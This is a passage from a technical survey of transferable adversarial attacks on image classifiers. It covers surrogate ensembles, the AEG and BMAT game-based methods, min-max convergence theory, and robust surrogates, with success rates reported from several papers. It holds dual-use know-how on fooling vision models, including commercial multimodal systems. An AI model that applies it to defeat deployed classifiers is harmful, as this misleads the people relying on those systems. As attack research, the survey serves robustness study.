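The newest results, on commercial systems that process images and text, support the same conclusion. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports an average success rate of 81.4% with three surrogates and between 60.0% and 74.9% with one or two. Even with one surrogate, the attack beat an earlier three-surrogate attack that succeeded 46.2% of the time, so most of the improvement comes from something other than the number of surrogates. The attack uses many crops of the image and randomly switches off parts of the surrogates. Its success rate fell to between 72.7% and 75.8% when the researchers changed the schedule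 for switching parts off.

Researchers who still choose surrogates deliberately tend to choose for variety. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) starts with the two object detectors whose gradients are least alike, then repeatedly adds the candidate least like those already chosen. Methods that adapt the surrogate itself still use the min-max idea. One such method, by Liu and colleagues, restores the surrogate's original parameters before each new batch of images.

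The methods with the best published results don't use worst-case weights. This doesn't show that such weights transfer badly, because none of the reweighting methods in these comparisons solves the worst-case game.

### Surrogate risk and the transfer gap

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain why variety helps by treating the surrogates and the target as draws from one distribution of models. The best perturbation has the highest expected loss over that distribution, but the attacker can only maximise the average loss over the surrogates at hand. The paper's bound on the resulting shortfall includes a term inversely proportional to the square root of the number of surrogates, so that term halves when the number rises from five to 20.

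For the squared loss, they also split the expected loss on an attacked input into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big]=\big(\bar f(x)-y\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big),$$

where $\bar f$ is the models' average output. The attacker gains if the average output is wrong, and also if the models disagree. This is an argument for varied surrogates, but a high score for disagreement isn't always what an attacker wants. Suppose the right label is 1 and there are two models. If both output 0, the expected loss is 1. If one outputs $-1$ and the other outputs 1, it is 2, although the second model is exactly right.

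A target often comes from a different distribution than the surrogates, for example when the attacker has convolutional networks and the target is a transformer. Zheng and colleagues therefore add a term for the mismatch. Let the risk $R$ be the attack's expected failure, so that lower is better for the attacker. Then

$$R_{\text{target}}=R_{\text{surrogate}}+\big(R_{\text{target}}-R_{\text{surrogate}}\big),$$

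and the difference in brackets is the transfer gap. In the two-model example, A has a surrogate risk of 0.45 under equal weights. If the target is model 2, its risk is 0.8 and the gap is 0.35. The equilibrium mixture has a higher surrogate risk, 0.52, but no gap for either model. A worst-case attack can thus remove the part of the gap that comes from not knowing which listed model is the target. It does nothing about unlisted ones.

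The full bound has the form

$$R_{\text{target}}\le \hat R_{\text{surrogate}}+\text{sharpness}+\frac{1}{c_1}D+c_2r+\varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat R_{\text{surrogate}}$ is the average failure on the surrogates used, and sharpness is how much this failure can rise when the attacked image changes slightly. $D$ measures how differently surrogates and targets can respond to perturbations whose surrogate risk is at most $r$. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the trade-off between these terms, and $\varepsilon$ accounts for the limited number of surrogates.

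The bound is a guide to what matters but can't certify an attack. Nobody can compute $D$ without the target. The simplest version of $D$ is the largest transfer gap over all perturbations that work well on the surrogates, so the bound then amounts to the fact that one gap is no larger than the largest. The term $\varepsilon$ is also too large to be useful. It is about 15 for the 299-by-299 colour images in the experiments, with 200 surrogates and sharpness measured over a radius equal to the budget, while the risk can't exceed 1. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 1 would take more than 46,000 independently drawn surrogates, and successive copies of a network in training aren't independent.

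A tester can still estimate the gap by leaving some models out of the list, crafting the attack on the rest, and comparing the failure rates on the two groups. Leaving out whole families works best, because the failure rate on a held-out ResNet is weak evidence about the rate on a transformer. The estimate applies to targets that resemble the held-out models, and the tester has to argue for that resemblance separately.

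## Training the attacker and a neural surrogate together

A list of downloaded models covers only a few of the networks the target could be. To train the attacker against a whole architecture, Bose and colleagues use neural networks for both the generator and the surrogate. The surrogate's weights change throughout training as it learns to classify the generator's output. Nobody can compute an exact best reply for either network, so both are trained with gradient updates. The method is called AEG, after the paper's title.

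### The generator and the training loop

The generator's encoder condenses the image $x$ into a description $\psi(x)$. The generator uses $\psi(x)$ to compute a probability for each of $K$ categories, where $K$ is the number of class labels, and draws one category $z$. A decoder then produces the perturbation from $\psi(x)$, $z$ and the correct label $y$.

This is a mixed strategy because $z$ is drawn at random. Bose and colleagues suggest that the category may correspond to the wrong label the attack aims for, although the training objective doesn't require this. On a dataset with ten classes, the generator can mix at most ten perturbations for each image.

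Training needs a gradient with respect to the category probabilities, and a random draw doesn't have one, since a tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves the drawn category the same. The Gumbel-softmax trick solves this by separating the randomness from the probabilities. For each category, draw $r_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and set $n_i=-\ln(-\ln r_i)$. The category with the largest $\ln p_i+n_i$ then has exactly the right distribution. Replacing the choice of the largest with a softmax gives

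$$z_i=\frac{\exp\big((\ln p_i+n_i)/t\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\ln p_j+n_j)/t\big)},$$

which is smooth in the probabilities. At a low temperature $t$, almost all the weight falls on one category. At a higher temperature, $z$ is a blend of several.

The decoder also has to respect the perturbation budget. Its last layer gives a value $s$ between 0 and 1 for every pixel value, and the perturbation is

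$$\delta=\epsilon\,(s-x).$$

Since $x$ is also between 0 and 1, no pixel value can change by more than $\epsilon$. The attacked image is $(1-\epsilon)x+\epsilon s$, which always has valid pixel values, so the attacker needs no projection step. However, the formula rules out some changes that the budget allows. For example, a mid-grey pixel with $x=0.5$ can move by at most $\epsilon/2$ in either direction, whereas an ordinary gradient attack can move it by $\epsilon$. If the code follows this description, AEG is at a disadvantage when compared with ordinary gradient attacks.

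Both networks train with the ExtraAdam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001. The surrogate minimises the payoff, including the clean-accuracy term with weight $\lambda$, while the generator maximises it. The generator takes up to 20 steps on a batch of images before the surrogate takes one, and it stops early if it has fooled the surrogate. Bose and colleagues found that the attacks were consistently strongest when the surrogate trained on projected-gradient examples as well as the generator's. They think a more robust surrogate gives the generator a more useful gradient.

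These choices make the procedure differ from the theoretical game. In the max-min problem, the surrogate should be fully trained against each generator, but here the generator gets most of the training steps, which is closer to the min-max order of adversarial training. The order wouldn't matter if an equilibrium existed, but the existence proof doesn't cover these networks. The surrogate also trains against a second attacker that isn't part of the game's payoff.

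### Why the players can circle

The simplest game in which ordinary gradient steps fail has the payoff $uw$. The attacker changes $u$ to raise the payoff, and the surrogate changes $w$ to lower it. The only equilibrium is $u=w=0$. The matching game with two models and two perturbations has the same form. If the attacker plays perturbation a with probability $\tfrac12+u$ and the model is A with probability $\tfrac12+w$, the attack succeeds with probability $\tfrac12+2uw$.

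Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked out what different gradient methods do in this game. If both players move at once with step size $\eta$, the updates are

$$u'=u+\eta w,\qquad w'=w-\eta u.$$

Squaring and adding gives $u'^2+w'^2=(1+\eta^2)(u^2+w^2)$, so each step takes the players further from the equilibrium. If they take turns instead, they circle it without getting closer, but the average of their positions converges to it.

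Extrapolation fixes this by having each player compute where both would be after an ordinary step, then apply the gradient from that point at the original position. The squared distance then shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$ per step. Starting at distance 1 with $\eta=0.5$, ten simultaneous steps end at distance 3.05, ten alternating steps at 0.98 and ten extrapolated steps at 0.35. Each extrapolated update requires a second gradient computation.

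ExtraAdam combines extrapolation with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. In their published reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Bose and colleagues said they chose extrapolation for its convergence guarantee. They acknowledged that the guarantee requires a convex-concave payoff and that convergence for general networks is an open question.

Besides circling, training can get trapped in an attractor that contains no stationary point. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, found that this can happen with probability arbitrarily close to 1 for a broad class of min-max methods. Their examples have only two dimensions and are almost as simple as $uw$.

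Solving each player's problem exactly doesn't guarantee convergence either. In the one-input example with $\epsilon=0.9$, exact best replies flip the sign of the weight forever. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* proves a similar result for linear classifiers with many features. If enough features have an average size below half the perturbation budget and the regularisation is strong enough, the weights never converge, even though the game has an equilibrium.

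A network can still be useful without having reached an equilibrium. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) examined networks that generate images by competing against a second network that tries to detect fakes. When these were trained with Adam and ExtraAdam on three datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, there was clear rotation around the points where training settled. The generator could still have improved at those points if its opponent had stayed fixed, so they weren't even local equilibria, but the images were excellent. The paper compares this to a ball on a rotating saddle, which stays in the middle because the downhill direction turns before the ball can roll off.

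### What the hardness results say

Two results from 2026 show that a better optimiser is unlikely to remove the difficulty in general. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that finding even an approximate stationary point is PPAD-hard when payoffs are smooth and each player chooses a point in its own box. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game is a well-known example. An algorithm for the min-max problem whose running time grew only polynomially with the dimension and the required accuracy would solve every problem in the class quickly.

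Unlike an earlier proof, the new one doesn't need constraints that tie the players' moves together. This matters here because the perturbation budget restricts only the attacker and doesn't depend on the surrogate's weights. Bernasconi and Castiglioni also connect the result to cycling. In ordinary minimisation, each good step lowers the loss, so the loss measures progress. Gradient descent-ascent has no such quantity in general, so the players can return to where they were.

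Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) then showed in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that the problem is still PPAD-hard even when the payoff is as simple as a quadratic polynomial with no squared terms and each variable appears in at most three terms.

The problem becomes manageable if the payoff is well behaved for just one player. When the minimiser's problem is convex, known algorithms find an approximate stationary point in polynomial time, even if the other player's problem is irregular. An attacker can make the surrogate's problem convex by retraining only its last layer, because cross-entropy is convex in those weights. Reweighting a fixed list of surrogates also works, because the payoff is linear in the weights assigned to them. In both cases the attacker gets only a stationary point, which may be a poor attack.

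Hardness results describe the worst case, and particular networks may be easier. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves that alternating gradient steps reach an approximate equilibrium between two-layer networks if they are wide enough and start from suitable random weights. The required width grows as $n^3/d$, for $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, that is over 300 million hidden units, ignoring constant factors. The proof also requires the payoff to consist of a strongly convex term for each player and a simple product of their outputs. AEG's payoff does not have this form, because the surrogate takes the generator's output as its input.

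### Symptoms to watch for

An obvious sign of cycling is a surrogate loss that keeps rising and falling. Another is a perturbation that reverses direction from one saved version of the generator to the next, which corresponds to the sign flips in the linear game.

A more reliable check is to save both networks at intervals and test every saved generator against every saved surrogate. If training is cycling, each generator will do well against the surrogate it last trained on and badly against some older ones. The attacker can still use the generators from such a run by picking one at random for each image, with the best probabilities given by the linear program for a table of attacks and models. Averaging the generators' weights has no such guarantee.

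A loss that has stopped moving may only mean that the generator is stuck. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis measure convergence by the Nash gap, which for the game without the clean-accuracy term is

$$\max_{g'}V(f,g')-\min_{f'}V(f',g).$$

This gap is how much the two players together could gain by switching to their best replies, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. In practice one has to estimate it by training a new generator against the frozen surrogate and a new surrogate against the frozen generator. Neither will be quite optimal, so the estimate will be too small. Training has therefore not reached an equilibrium if the estimate is large, and may not have reached one even if it is small. The second term matters most for the attacker because it is the F-entropy of the attacked data, which determines the guarantee.

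### The three experiments of 2020

Bose and colleagues tested AEG on small images, with $\epsilon=0.3$ on MNIST and $\epsilon=0.03125$ on CIFAR-10. They compared it with the iterated attack with momentum and three related attacks. DI randomly resizes and pads the image at every step, TID also smooths the gradient, and SGM gives more weight to gradients that pass through a network's skip connections. They ran each of these attacks for 100 steps, often five to ten times as many as in the original papers.

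In the first experiment, the attacker knew the target's architecture but not its training data. The researchers split each dataset at random into parts of 10,000 examples, trained a classifier on each part, and used one classifier as the starting surrogate and the others as targets. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, AEG succeeded 87.0% of the time, DI 84.0%, SGM 60.5% and plain momentum 56.8%. TID succeeded only 9.1% of the time, probably because its settings came from work on much larger images. On MNIST, AEG and DI tied at 89.5%.

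In the second experiment, the attacker knew the training data but not the architecture. Each entry below gives the target's error rate under AEG, then under the best of the other attacks.

| Surrogate | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.8 / 77.4 | 97.1 / 90.2 | 80.2 / 74.0 | 93.1 / 87.1 | 88.4 / 85.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.7 / 61.1 | 97.3 / 69.1 | 81.8 / 61.9 | 96.7 / 77.1 | 92.7 / 71.6 |
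| VGG-16 | 97.5 / 65.1 | 96.1 / 64.5 | 85.2 / 58.8 | 94.1 / 64.1 | 89.5 / 60.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 40.8 / 69.1 | 70.6 / 88.6 | 98.5 / 99.9 | 88.2 / 91.2 | 89.6 / 91.5 |
| Wide ResNet, "new" AEG | 86.2 / 69.1 | 94.1 / 88.6 | 81.1 / 99.9 | 93.1 / 91.2 | 89.2 / 91.5 |

AEG's results in the first three rows are strong. It leads by 26 to 32 percentage points on every target when VGG-16 is the surrogate. The last two rows are from the appendix. With a Wide ResNet as the surrogate, AEG loses to another attack on all five targets, and the version labelled "new" loses on two.

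The third experiment targeted four CIFAR-10 models defended by ensemble adversarial training, in which a model is trained on adversarial examples crafted on other networks. AEG raised their error rates to between 41.4% and 52.2%. The best of the other attacks reached 33.1% on ResNet-18, 28.8% on Wide ResNet, 31.3% on DenseNet-121 and 42.2% on Inception-v3.

The fifth target was a public model trained with ordinary adversarial training. Its error rate was 12.9% on clean images, 17.2% under the best other attack and only 21.6% under AEG. The MNIST model with the same defence reached an error rate of 5.9%.

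### Testing the headline gains

Bose and colleagues report in their abstract average improvements of 29.9% on undefended models and 47.2% on robust ones. These are relative improvements, which can make small changes look large. On the adversarially trained MNIST model, for example, raising the error rate from 3.1% to 5.9% counts as a 90% improvement.

The 29.9% average also leaves out the Wide ResNet surrogate, which would lower it to about 23% with the "new" AEG and 19% with the first version. The abstract by Bose and colleagues on Meta's website gives 27.5% instead of 29.9%, so the results evidently changed between versions of the paper.

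One reviewer of the paper by Bose and colleagues saw no advantage over the other attacks, and another pointed to the poor results with the Wide ResNet. The meta-review agreed that the experiments didn't always show that the method was useful. But in their reply, which NeurIPS published, the authors reported weaker results than in the final paper, including a drop against ensemble adversarial training, so part of the criticism doesn't apply to the final results.

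A reviewer suggested that a simpler method, training several models and attacking all of them together, might do as well, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. The other attacks used one ordinary surrogate, whereas AEG's surrogate changed throughout training and was also trained on projected-gradient examples. Some of AEG's lead may therefore come from having a robust surrogate rather than from the game. An experiment that gave every attack the same robust surrogate would separate the effect of the surrogate's robustness from the effect of the game.

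According to the author response, AEG takes a lot of computation to train, but crafting an example afterwards takes only one pass through the generator. The training is therefore worthwhile for attacking thousands of similar images, but not for attacking a single photograph. The reviewers' criticism of the small datasets still stands, and the paper names scaling to ImageNet as a major challenge.

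Independent confirmation is also missing. Mofakhami, who reproduced the two-moons example, tried to run the released code for the neural experiments in 2022. The repository lacked the trained classifiers, and the code still produced errors after one of the authors helped find them. Mofakhami gave up without a result that could confirm or contradict the published numbers.

### BMAT adapts the surrogate during each attack

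A more recent method brings the idea to ImageNet by dropping the generator. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues presented BMAT, short for Bilevel-Minimax Adversarial Transfer, which plays a short game for each batch of images. In the notation used so far, the inner game is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\min_\omega\;\Big[L(f_\omega(x+\delta),y)+\tau L(f_\omega(x),y)\Big].$$

The weight $\tau$ serves the same purpose as $\lambda$, except that the clean-accuracy term uses the images under attack instead of a reference dataset. Setting $\tau$ to 0.1 or 0.5 worked relatively well.

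Solving this game exactly would be a mistake, because on a single image the surrogate could learn to output $y$ for every input. BMAT avoids this by starting from a pretrained surrogate and taking only a few steps, typically five or ten. It restores the original weights before the next batch so that the changes don't accumulate. In one illustration, the surrogate's loss fell by about 5% over roughly ten steps. In effect, the hypothesis class is a small neighbourhood of the pretrained model.

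Each step uses a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the perturbation and the weights, and both players then update simultaneously. This update spirals outwards in the game with payoff $uw$, but the drift may not matter much over so few steps.

The second part of BMAT is a learned starting perturbation, whereas an ordinary attack starts from zero or random noise. BMAT runs the short game from a trial start, measures how well the resulting perturbation fools a second model, and adjusts the start to fool that model better. It repeats this two or three times, then runs a standard ten-step attack from the learned start. The second model is either a different network (Inception-v3 in the main ImageNet experiments) or a randomised version of the surrogate.

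Adjusting the starting point in BMAT requires knowing how the final perturbation depends on it. Tracing the gradient back through every step would take too much memory, so Liu and colleagues use a formula from the implicit function theorem, which describes how a solution moves when the problem changes. The theorem only loosely justifies this use, because the starting point doesn't appear in the inner objective, and an exact, isolated solution wouldn't move if the starting point changed slightly. The formula is best regarded as a heuristic for a search that stops early.

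Their theorem concerns the adjustments to the start. After $T$ rounds with suitable step sizes, the average squared gradient of the outer objective is at most

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt T}+\text{three error terms},$$

where the errors come from the approximate gradient and from not solving the inner game for the perturbation and the weights. The theorem therefore promises an approximately stationary start if those errors are small. It doesn't show that they are. The supporting bound on the inner game contains a factor $(1+\beta^2L^2)^{k}$, with step size $\beta$, a smoothness constant $L$ and $k$ inner steps, so it gets worse with every step. Nothing in the theorem concerns an unseen target, and the experiments use a $T$ of about three.

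### Results on ImageNet

The surrogate was a ResNet-50, and the ten targets were four convolutional networks, three networks with ensemble adversarial training and three transformers. The table shows average success rates when BMAT builds on DI with momentum. The "fast" version returns to the fixed surrogate for the final attack, while the "full" version keeps updating it.

| Attack | Convolutional | Ensemble-trained | Transformers | All ten |
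|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI with momentum | 55.95% | 29.57% | 27.60% | 39.53% |
| BMAT, fast, no second network | 66.75% | 37.97% | 28.13% | 46.53% |
| BMAT, full, no second network | 68.63% | 42.00% | 30.67% | 49.25% |
| BMAT with Inception-v3 | 65.73% | 44.50% | 32.43% | 49.37% |

BMAT helps most on the convolutional and ensemble-trained targets. When it starts from plain projected gradient descent, a weaker attack, its success rates are still low, rising from 20.1% to 28.0% on convolutional networks and from 9.4% to 12.5% on transformers. Liu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 23.28% across 24 combinations of BMAT with other attacks.

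The rows without a second network give the fairer comparison. Four of the ten targets, including all three ensemble-trained ones, belong to the Inception family, so tuning the starting point on a second network, Inception-v3, gives the attacker some information about them.

More computing time alone doesn't explain the improvement. Projected gradient descent had an average success rate of 13.7% with 40 steps, no better than with 20, while BMAT reached 18.6%. However, in the experiment in the table, BMAT took about 1.5 seconds per image instead of 0.35 and used three times as much memory.

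### The game or the starting point

The difference between fast and full BMAT isolates the effect of continuing to update the surrogate during the final attack, which adds 2.7 percentage points on average and 2.5 on transformers. The fast version leads the ordinary attack by 7.0 points, but by only half a point on transformers. It is harder to separate the effects of the game and the learned start in this lead, because the short game also shapes the start.

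Only the semantic segmentation experiment, in which a model labels every pixel of a street scene, removes the surrogate updates completely. The score below measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions, so lower is better for the attacker. The first row for each surrogate averages over the seven other convolutional networks.

| Surrogate | Target | Momentum | With learned start | With learned start and surrogate updates |
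|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | Convolutional | 4.16 | 2.89 | 3.28 |
| FCN | Segformer | 27.81 | 27.16 | 26.58 |
| FCN | Setr | 38.75 | 40.07 | 38.35 |
| DLV3-R50 | Convolutional | 5.24 | 2.22 | 2.71 |
| DLV3-R50 | Segformer | 32.99 | 29.78 | 28.53 |
| DLV3-R50 | Setr | 43.38 | 44.42 | 42.61 |

Against convolutional targets, the entire gain comes from the learned start, and the surrogate updates reduce it. Against the two transformers, Segformer and Setr, the updates improve the attack in every case, by 0.6 to 1.8 points. On Setr, the attack is weaker than plain momentum with the learned start alone, but stronger once the updates are added. This fits the purpose of the game, since the surrogate's peculiarities are least likely to carry over to a different kind of network.

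Other results suggest that the starting perturbation matters more. Going from one to three rounds of adjusting the start improved the segmentation attacks noticeably, while more steps of the inner game brought only marginal gains. On ImageNet, a much simpler warm start that carries over momentum, without a game, raised the momentum attack's average success rate from 20.9% to 23.9%, while BMAT reached 30.0%. Liu and colleagues don't report results for the surrogate updates without a learned start, so we don't yet know how much the game would achieve by itself.

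## Deciding whether the surrogate should be adversarially trained

A surrogate that plays the game well becomes more robust. Surrogates adapted during the attack, as in BMAT, gain only a little robustness. An attacker could instead download an already adversarially trained network and run an ordinary attack on it. A perturbation strong enough to fool that network would plausibly fool a less robust one too.

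The theory doesn't guarantee that adversarially training the surrogate makes attacks transfer better. Its guarantee applies to attacks that succeed even against the best reply from a whole hypothesis class, and fooling one robust model in that class is a much weaker condition. A robust network may also have learned to ignore the features that make an ordinary network easy to fool, in which case an attack on it won't change those features. In most experiments, robust surrogates work better against robust targets, but results for ordinary targets are mixed.

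### Matching the surrogate to the target

Fenaux and colleagues ran the largest test, with nine attacks, 18 surrogate models and 163 target models. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public benchmark of defences. All attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the targets' error rates, averaged over the nine attacks. For each dataset, it shows the defended surrogate with median robustness.

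| Dataset | Surrogate | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No attack | 5.98% | 12.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 77.41% | 14.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 26.83% | 21.28% |
| ImageNet | No attack | 24.22% | 28.34% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 57.43% | 30.04% |
| ImageNet | Defended | 32.38% | 32.56% |

On average, attackers do best when the surrogate matches the target. A mismatch costs far more against undefended targets, because nothing in the study does much damage to defended ones. The stronger attacks gain more from matching than the averages suggest. One of them is VNI-FGSM, a momentum attack that also uses gradients from points around the current image. Switching it to a defended surrogate raised the errors it added to defended targets from 3.40 to 17.19 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 1.67 to 8.07 on ImageNet. Those are factors of 5.1 and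 4.8. (The paper's text gives about 4 and 3.86, which appear to be the increases divided by the starting figures.)

There are exceptions. Two of the weakest attacks did slightly better against defended ImageNet targets when they used an undefended surrogate. Another attack, LGV, raised the error rate of undefended CIFAR-10 targets to 91.89% even with the defended surrogate. LGV continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking it, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this removes the surrogate's robustness.

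They also tested whether a more robust surrogate is better against defended targets, using ten CIFAR-10 surrogates from across the robustness ranking. The correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack, and they conclude that robustness matters little here. But with only ten surrogates, a correlation of 0.5 could easily be chance, so a moderate effect is still possible. A linear correlation would also miss transfer that rises and then falls as robustness increases.

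### The surrogate-choice game

Fenaux and colleagues turn these measurements into a small game. The attacker chooses an undefended or a defended surrogate, the defender chooses an undefended or a defended target, and the payoff is the target's error rate. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the payoffs in per cent are:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
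| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the attacker always uses a defended surrogate, the defender prefers an undefended model, and the attacker then wants to switch as well. Suppose the attacker uses an undefended surrogate with probability $p$. The error rate is $34.84+23.32p$ for an undefended target and $36.41-6.40p$ for a defended one. These are equal at

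$$p=\frac{1.57}{29.72}\approx 5.28\%,$$

which guarantees the attacker 36.07. If the defender deploys an undefended model with probability $q$, the undefended surrogate earns $30.01+28.15q$ and the defended one earns $36.41-1.57q$. These are equal at

$$q=\frac{6.40}{29.72}\approx 21.53\%,$$

and the value is again 36.07.

If the defender must announce one of the two choices and keep to it, the attacker matches the announcement, so an undefended model has an error rate of 58.16% and a defended one 36.41%. The defender therefore announces a defended model, and its error rate is 0.34 points higher than with the secret mixture. The increase comes from giving up randomness, since announcing only the probabilities would not raise the error rate.

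On CIFAR-10, the same attack gives a pure equilibrium. With an undefended surrogate, defending the target lowers its error rate from 85.55% to 15.68%. With a defended surrogate, it lowers the rate only from 29.82% to 29.47%. The defender therefore chooses a defended target and the attacker replies with a defended surrogate, which gives an error rate of 29.47%. Announcing the choice doesn't change this outcome.

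### How much disclosure costs

Across nine attacks and two datasets, disclosure led to a loss in 11 of 18 games. The largest loss was 1.04 points, for AutoAttack, a standard package of strong attacks, on CIFAR-10. An attacker free to choose the attack as well as the surrogate would use VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, where disclosure causes no loss. On ImageNet, the loss in this larger game is 0.18 points.

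Measurement error could account for the smaller losses. The loss of 0.34 points depends on the gap between 34.84 and 36.41, and it changes by about 0.2 points for each point of error in that gap. One model's error rate on the 5,000 ImageNet images has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points. Some of this cancels because all the models saw the same images, but the choice of models adds uncertainty, since the defended average covers only 17 targets and a single surrogate. The loss is 0.41 points with the most robust of the three defended surrogates and 0.53 with the least robust. On CIFAR-10, the least robust surrogate even makes the equilibrium mixed, with a loss of 0.03 points.

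The count of 11 out of 18 is also weaker evidence than it looks. A defender restricted to fixed choices can never do better than one who may also randomise, so noise can make the restriction falsely appear to hurt the defender but never to help. The 1.04 points for AutoAttack are more reliable because the underlying gap is 8.5 points.

Most of the defender's loss from disclosure comes from defended models' lower accuracy on clean images. With the defended surrogate, VNI-FGSM adds 10.62 points of error to undefended ImageNet targets and 8.07 to defended ones. If the payoff counted only the errors added by the attack, defending would be better against either surrogate, and disclosure would not hurt the defender. With this payoff, the loss from disclosure exceeds 0.01 points in only three of the 18 games and is at most 0.27. A defender who cares about every mistake should still use the full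 error rate, but secrecy then helps mainly because it lets the defender use the more accurate undefended model some of the time.

In practice, disclosing that the target is defended could raise the error rate much more than it does in the game, where the attacker at equilibrium already uses a defended surrogate almost 95% of the time. Fenaux and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks craft attacks only on undefended surrogates, and a real attacker might do the same. If such an attacker learned that the target was defended and switched to a defended surrogate, the error rate under VNI-FGSM would rise by 6.40 points on ImageNet and 13.79 on CIFAR-10.

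### Slightly robust surrogates

Earlier work found that a robust surrogate can help against ordinary targets too, as long as it is only slightly robust. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) attacked versions of ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained with perturbations of different sizes, measured by Euclidean length. A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, changes each pixel value by less than a tenth of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. The attacks were targeted and could change each value by up to 16 steps.

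The table gives average success rates over ten undefended targets, including two transformers. The logit loss raises the score of the chosen label directly, before the network converts scores into probabilities.

| Loss used in the attack | Ordinary surrogate | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 10.3% | 43.9% | 53.9% |
| Logit | 35.0% | 62.5% | 52.2% |

With the logit loss, transfer to convolutional targets peaked at an adversarial training strength of about 0.1 and fell as training became stronger. Attacks transferred better to transformers when the surrogate was more robust, with success against CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, rising from 0.4% to 11.2% and then to 26.7%. Against adversarially trained targets, ordinary surrogates were almost useless, and success rose with the surrogate's robustness.

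Springer and colleagues think that slightly robust networks rely on features that many ordinary networks share, while very robust ones discard too many of the fragile features that ordinary networks use. To test this, they changed one image so that the surrogate's representation of it matched that of a second image, then measured how similar the two images' representations were in a target network. The similarity was highest for slightly robust surrogates.

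*Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller benefit. With a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on perturbations of length only 0.01, the logit attack's average success on four targets rose from 38.6% to 46.0%, although its success on VGG-16 fell. The success of CFM, a stronger attack, rose only from 60.9% to 64.9%. A stronger attack may already provide some of the benefit of a robust surrogate.

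### Smoothness and gradient similarity

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the rise and fall by two properties of the surrogate. One is the smoothness of its loss, meaning how little the gradient changes as the image changes. They measure this by the largest eigenvalue $\sigma$ of the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels, where a smaller value means a smoother loss. The other is gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's:

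$$\frac{\nabla L_s\cdot\nabla L_t}{\|\nabla L_s\|\,\|\nabla L_t\|}.$$

The surrogate's similarity to the target determines whether the attacker's initial direction also works against the target. A smoother surrogate lets the attacker move further before that direction becomes inaccurate.

Adversarial training improves smoothness. It penalises the largest rise in loss within a distance $r$ of the image. If the clean image is at a minimum of the loss, this rise is approximately $\tfrac12\sigma r^2$, so reducing the penalty reduces $\sigma$. In the experiments, smoothness improved quickly at small training budgets and then levelled off, while similarity to ordinary targets kept falling, so transfer rose at first and then declined. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that similarity falls because attacked images don't look like natural data, so a network trained on them learns a slightly different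 task.

They also compared ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates at three attack budgets. The table gives average success rates over four ordinary targets, with the ordinary surrogate's rate listed first. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Test | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 55.2% → 57.0% | 81.1% → 86.9% | 93.8% → 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 21.6% → 24.5% | 46.1% → 60.3% | 63.7% → 78.2% |
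| ImageNette, untargeted | 11.3% → 16.6% | 27.1% → 58.1% | 59.1% → 97.1% |

At a budget of 4/255, the gains on CIFAR-10 are about the same size as the variation between training runs. On ImageNette, the gain grows from 5 points to 38 as the budget quadruples. This fits the smoothness explanation, since smoothness should matter more when the attack moves further from the original image.

A surrogate can also be made smooth without adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues combined sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, with a penalty on how fast the outputs change with the pixels. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, untargeted attacks on this surrogate succeeded 81.0% of the time, far more often than with either surrogate in the table.

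### A case where the robust surrogate always wins

*Defense That Attacks* reports a stronger result. It compares ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four small surrogates on eight larger architectures, also in both versions. The attacks were untargeted with a budget of 16/255. Converted from accuracy to error rates, the averages are:

| | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
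|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 67.12% | 51.91% |
| Adversarially trained surrogate | 73.42% | 86.84% |

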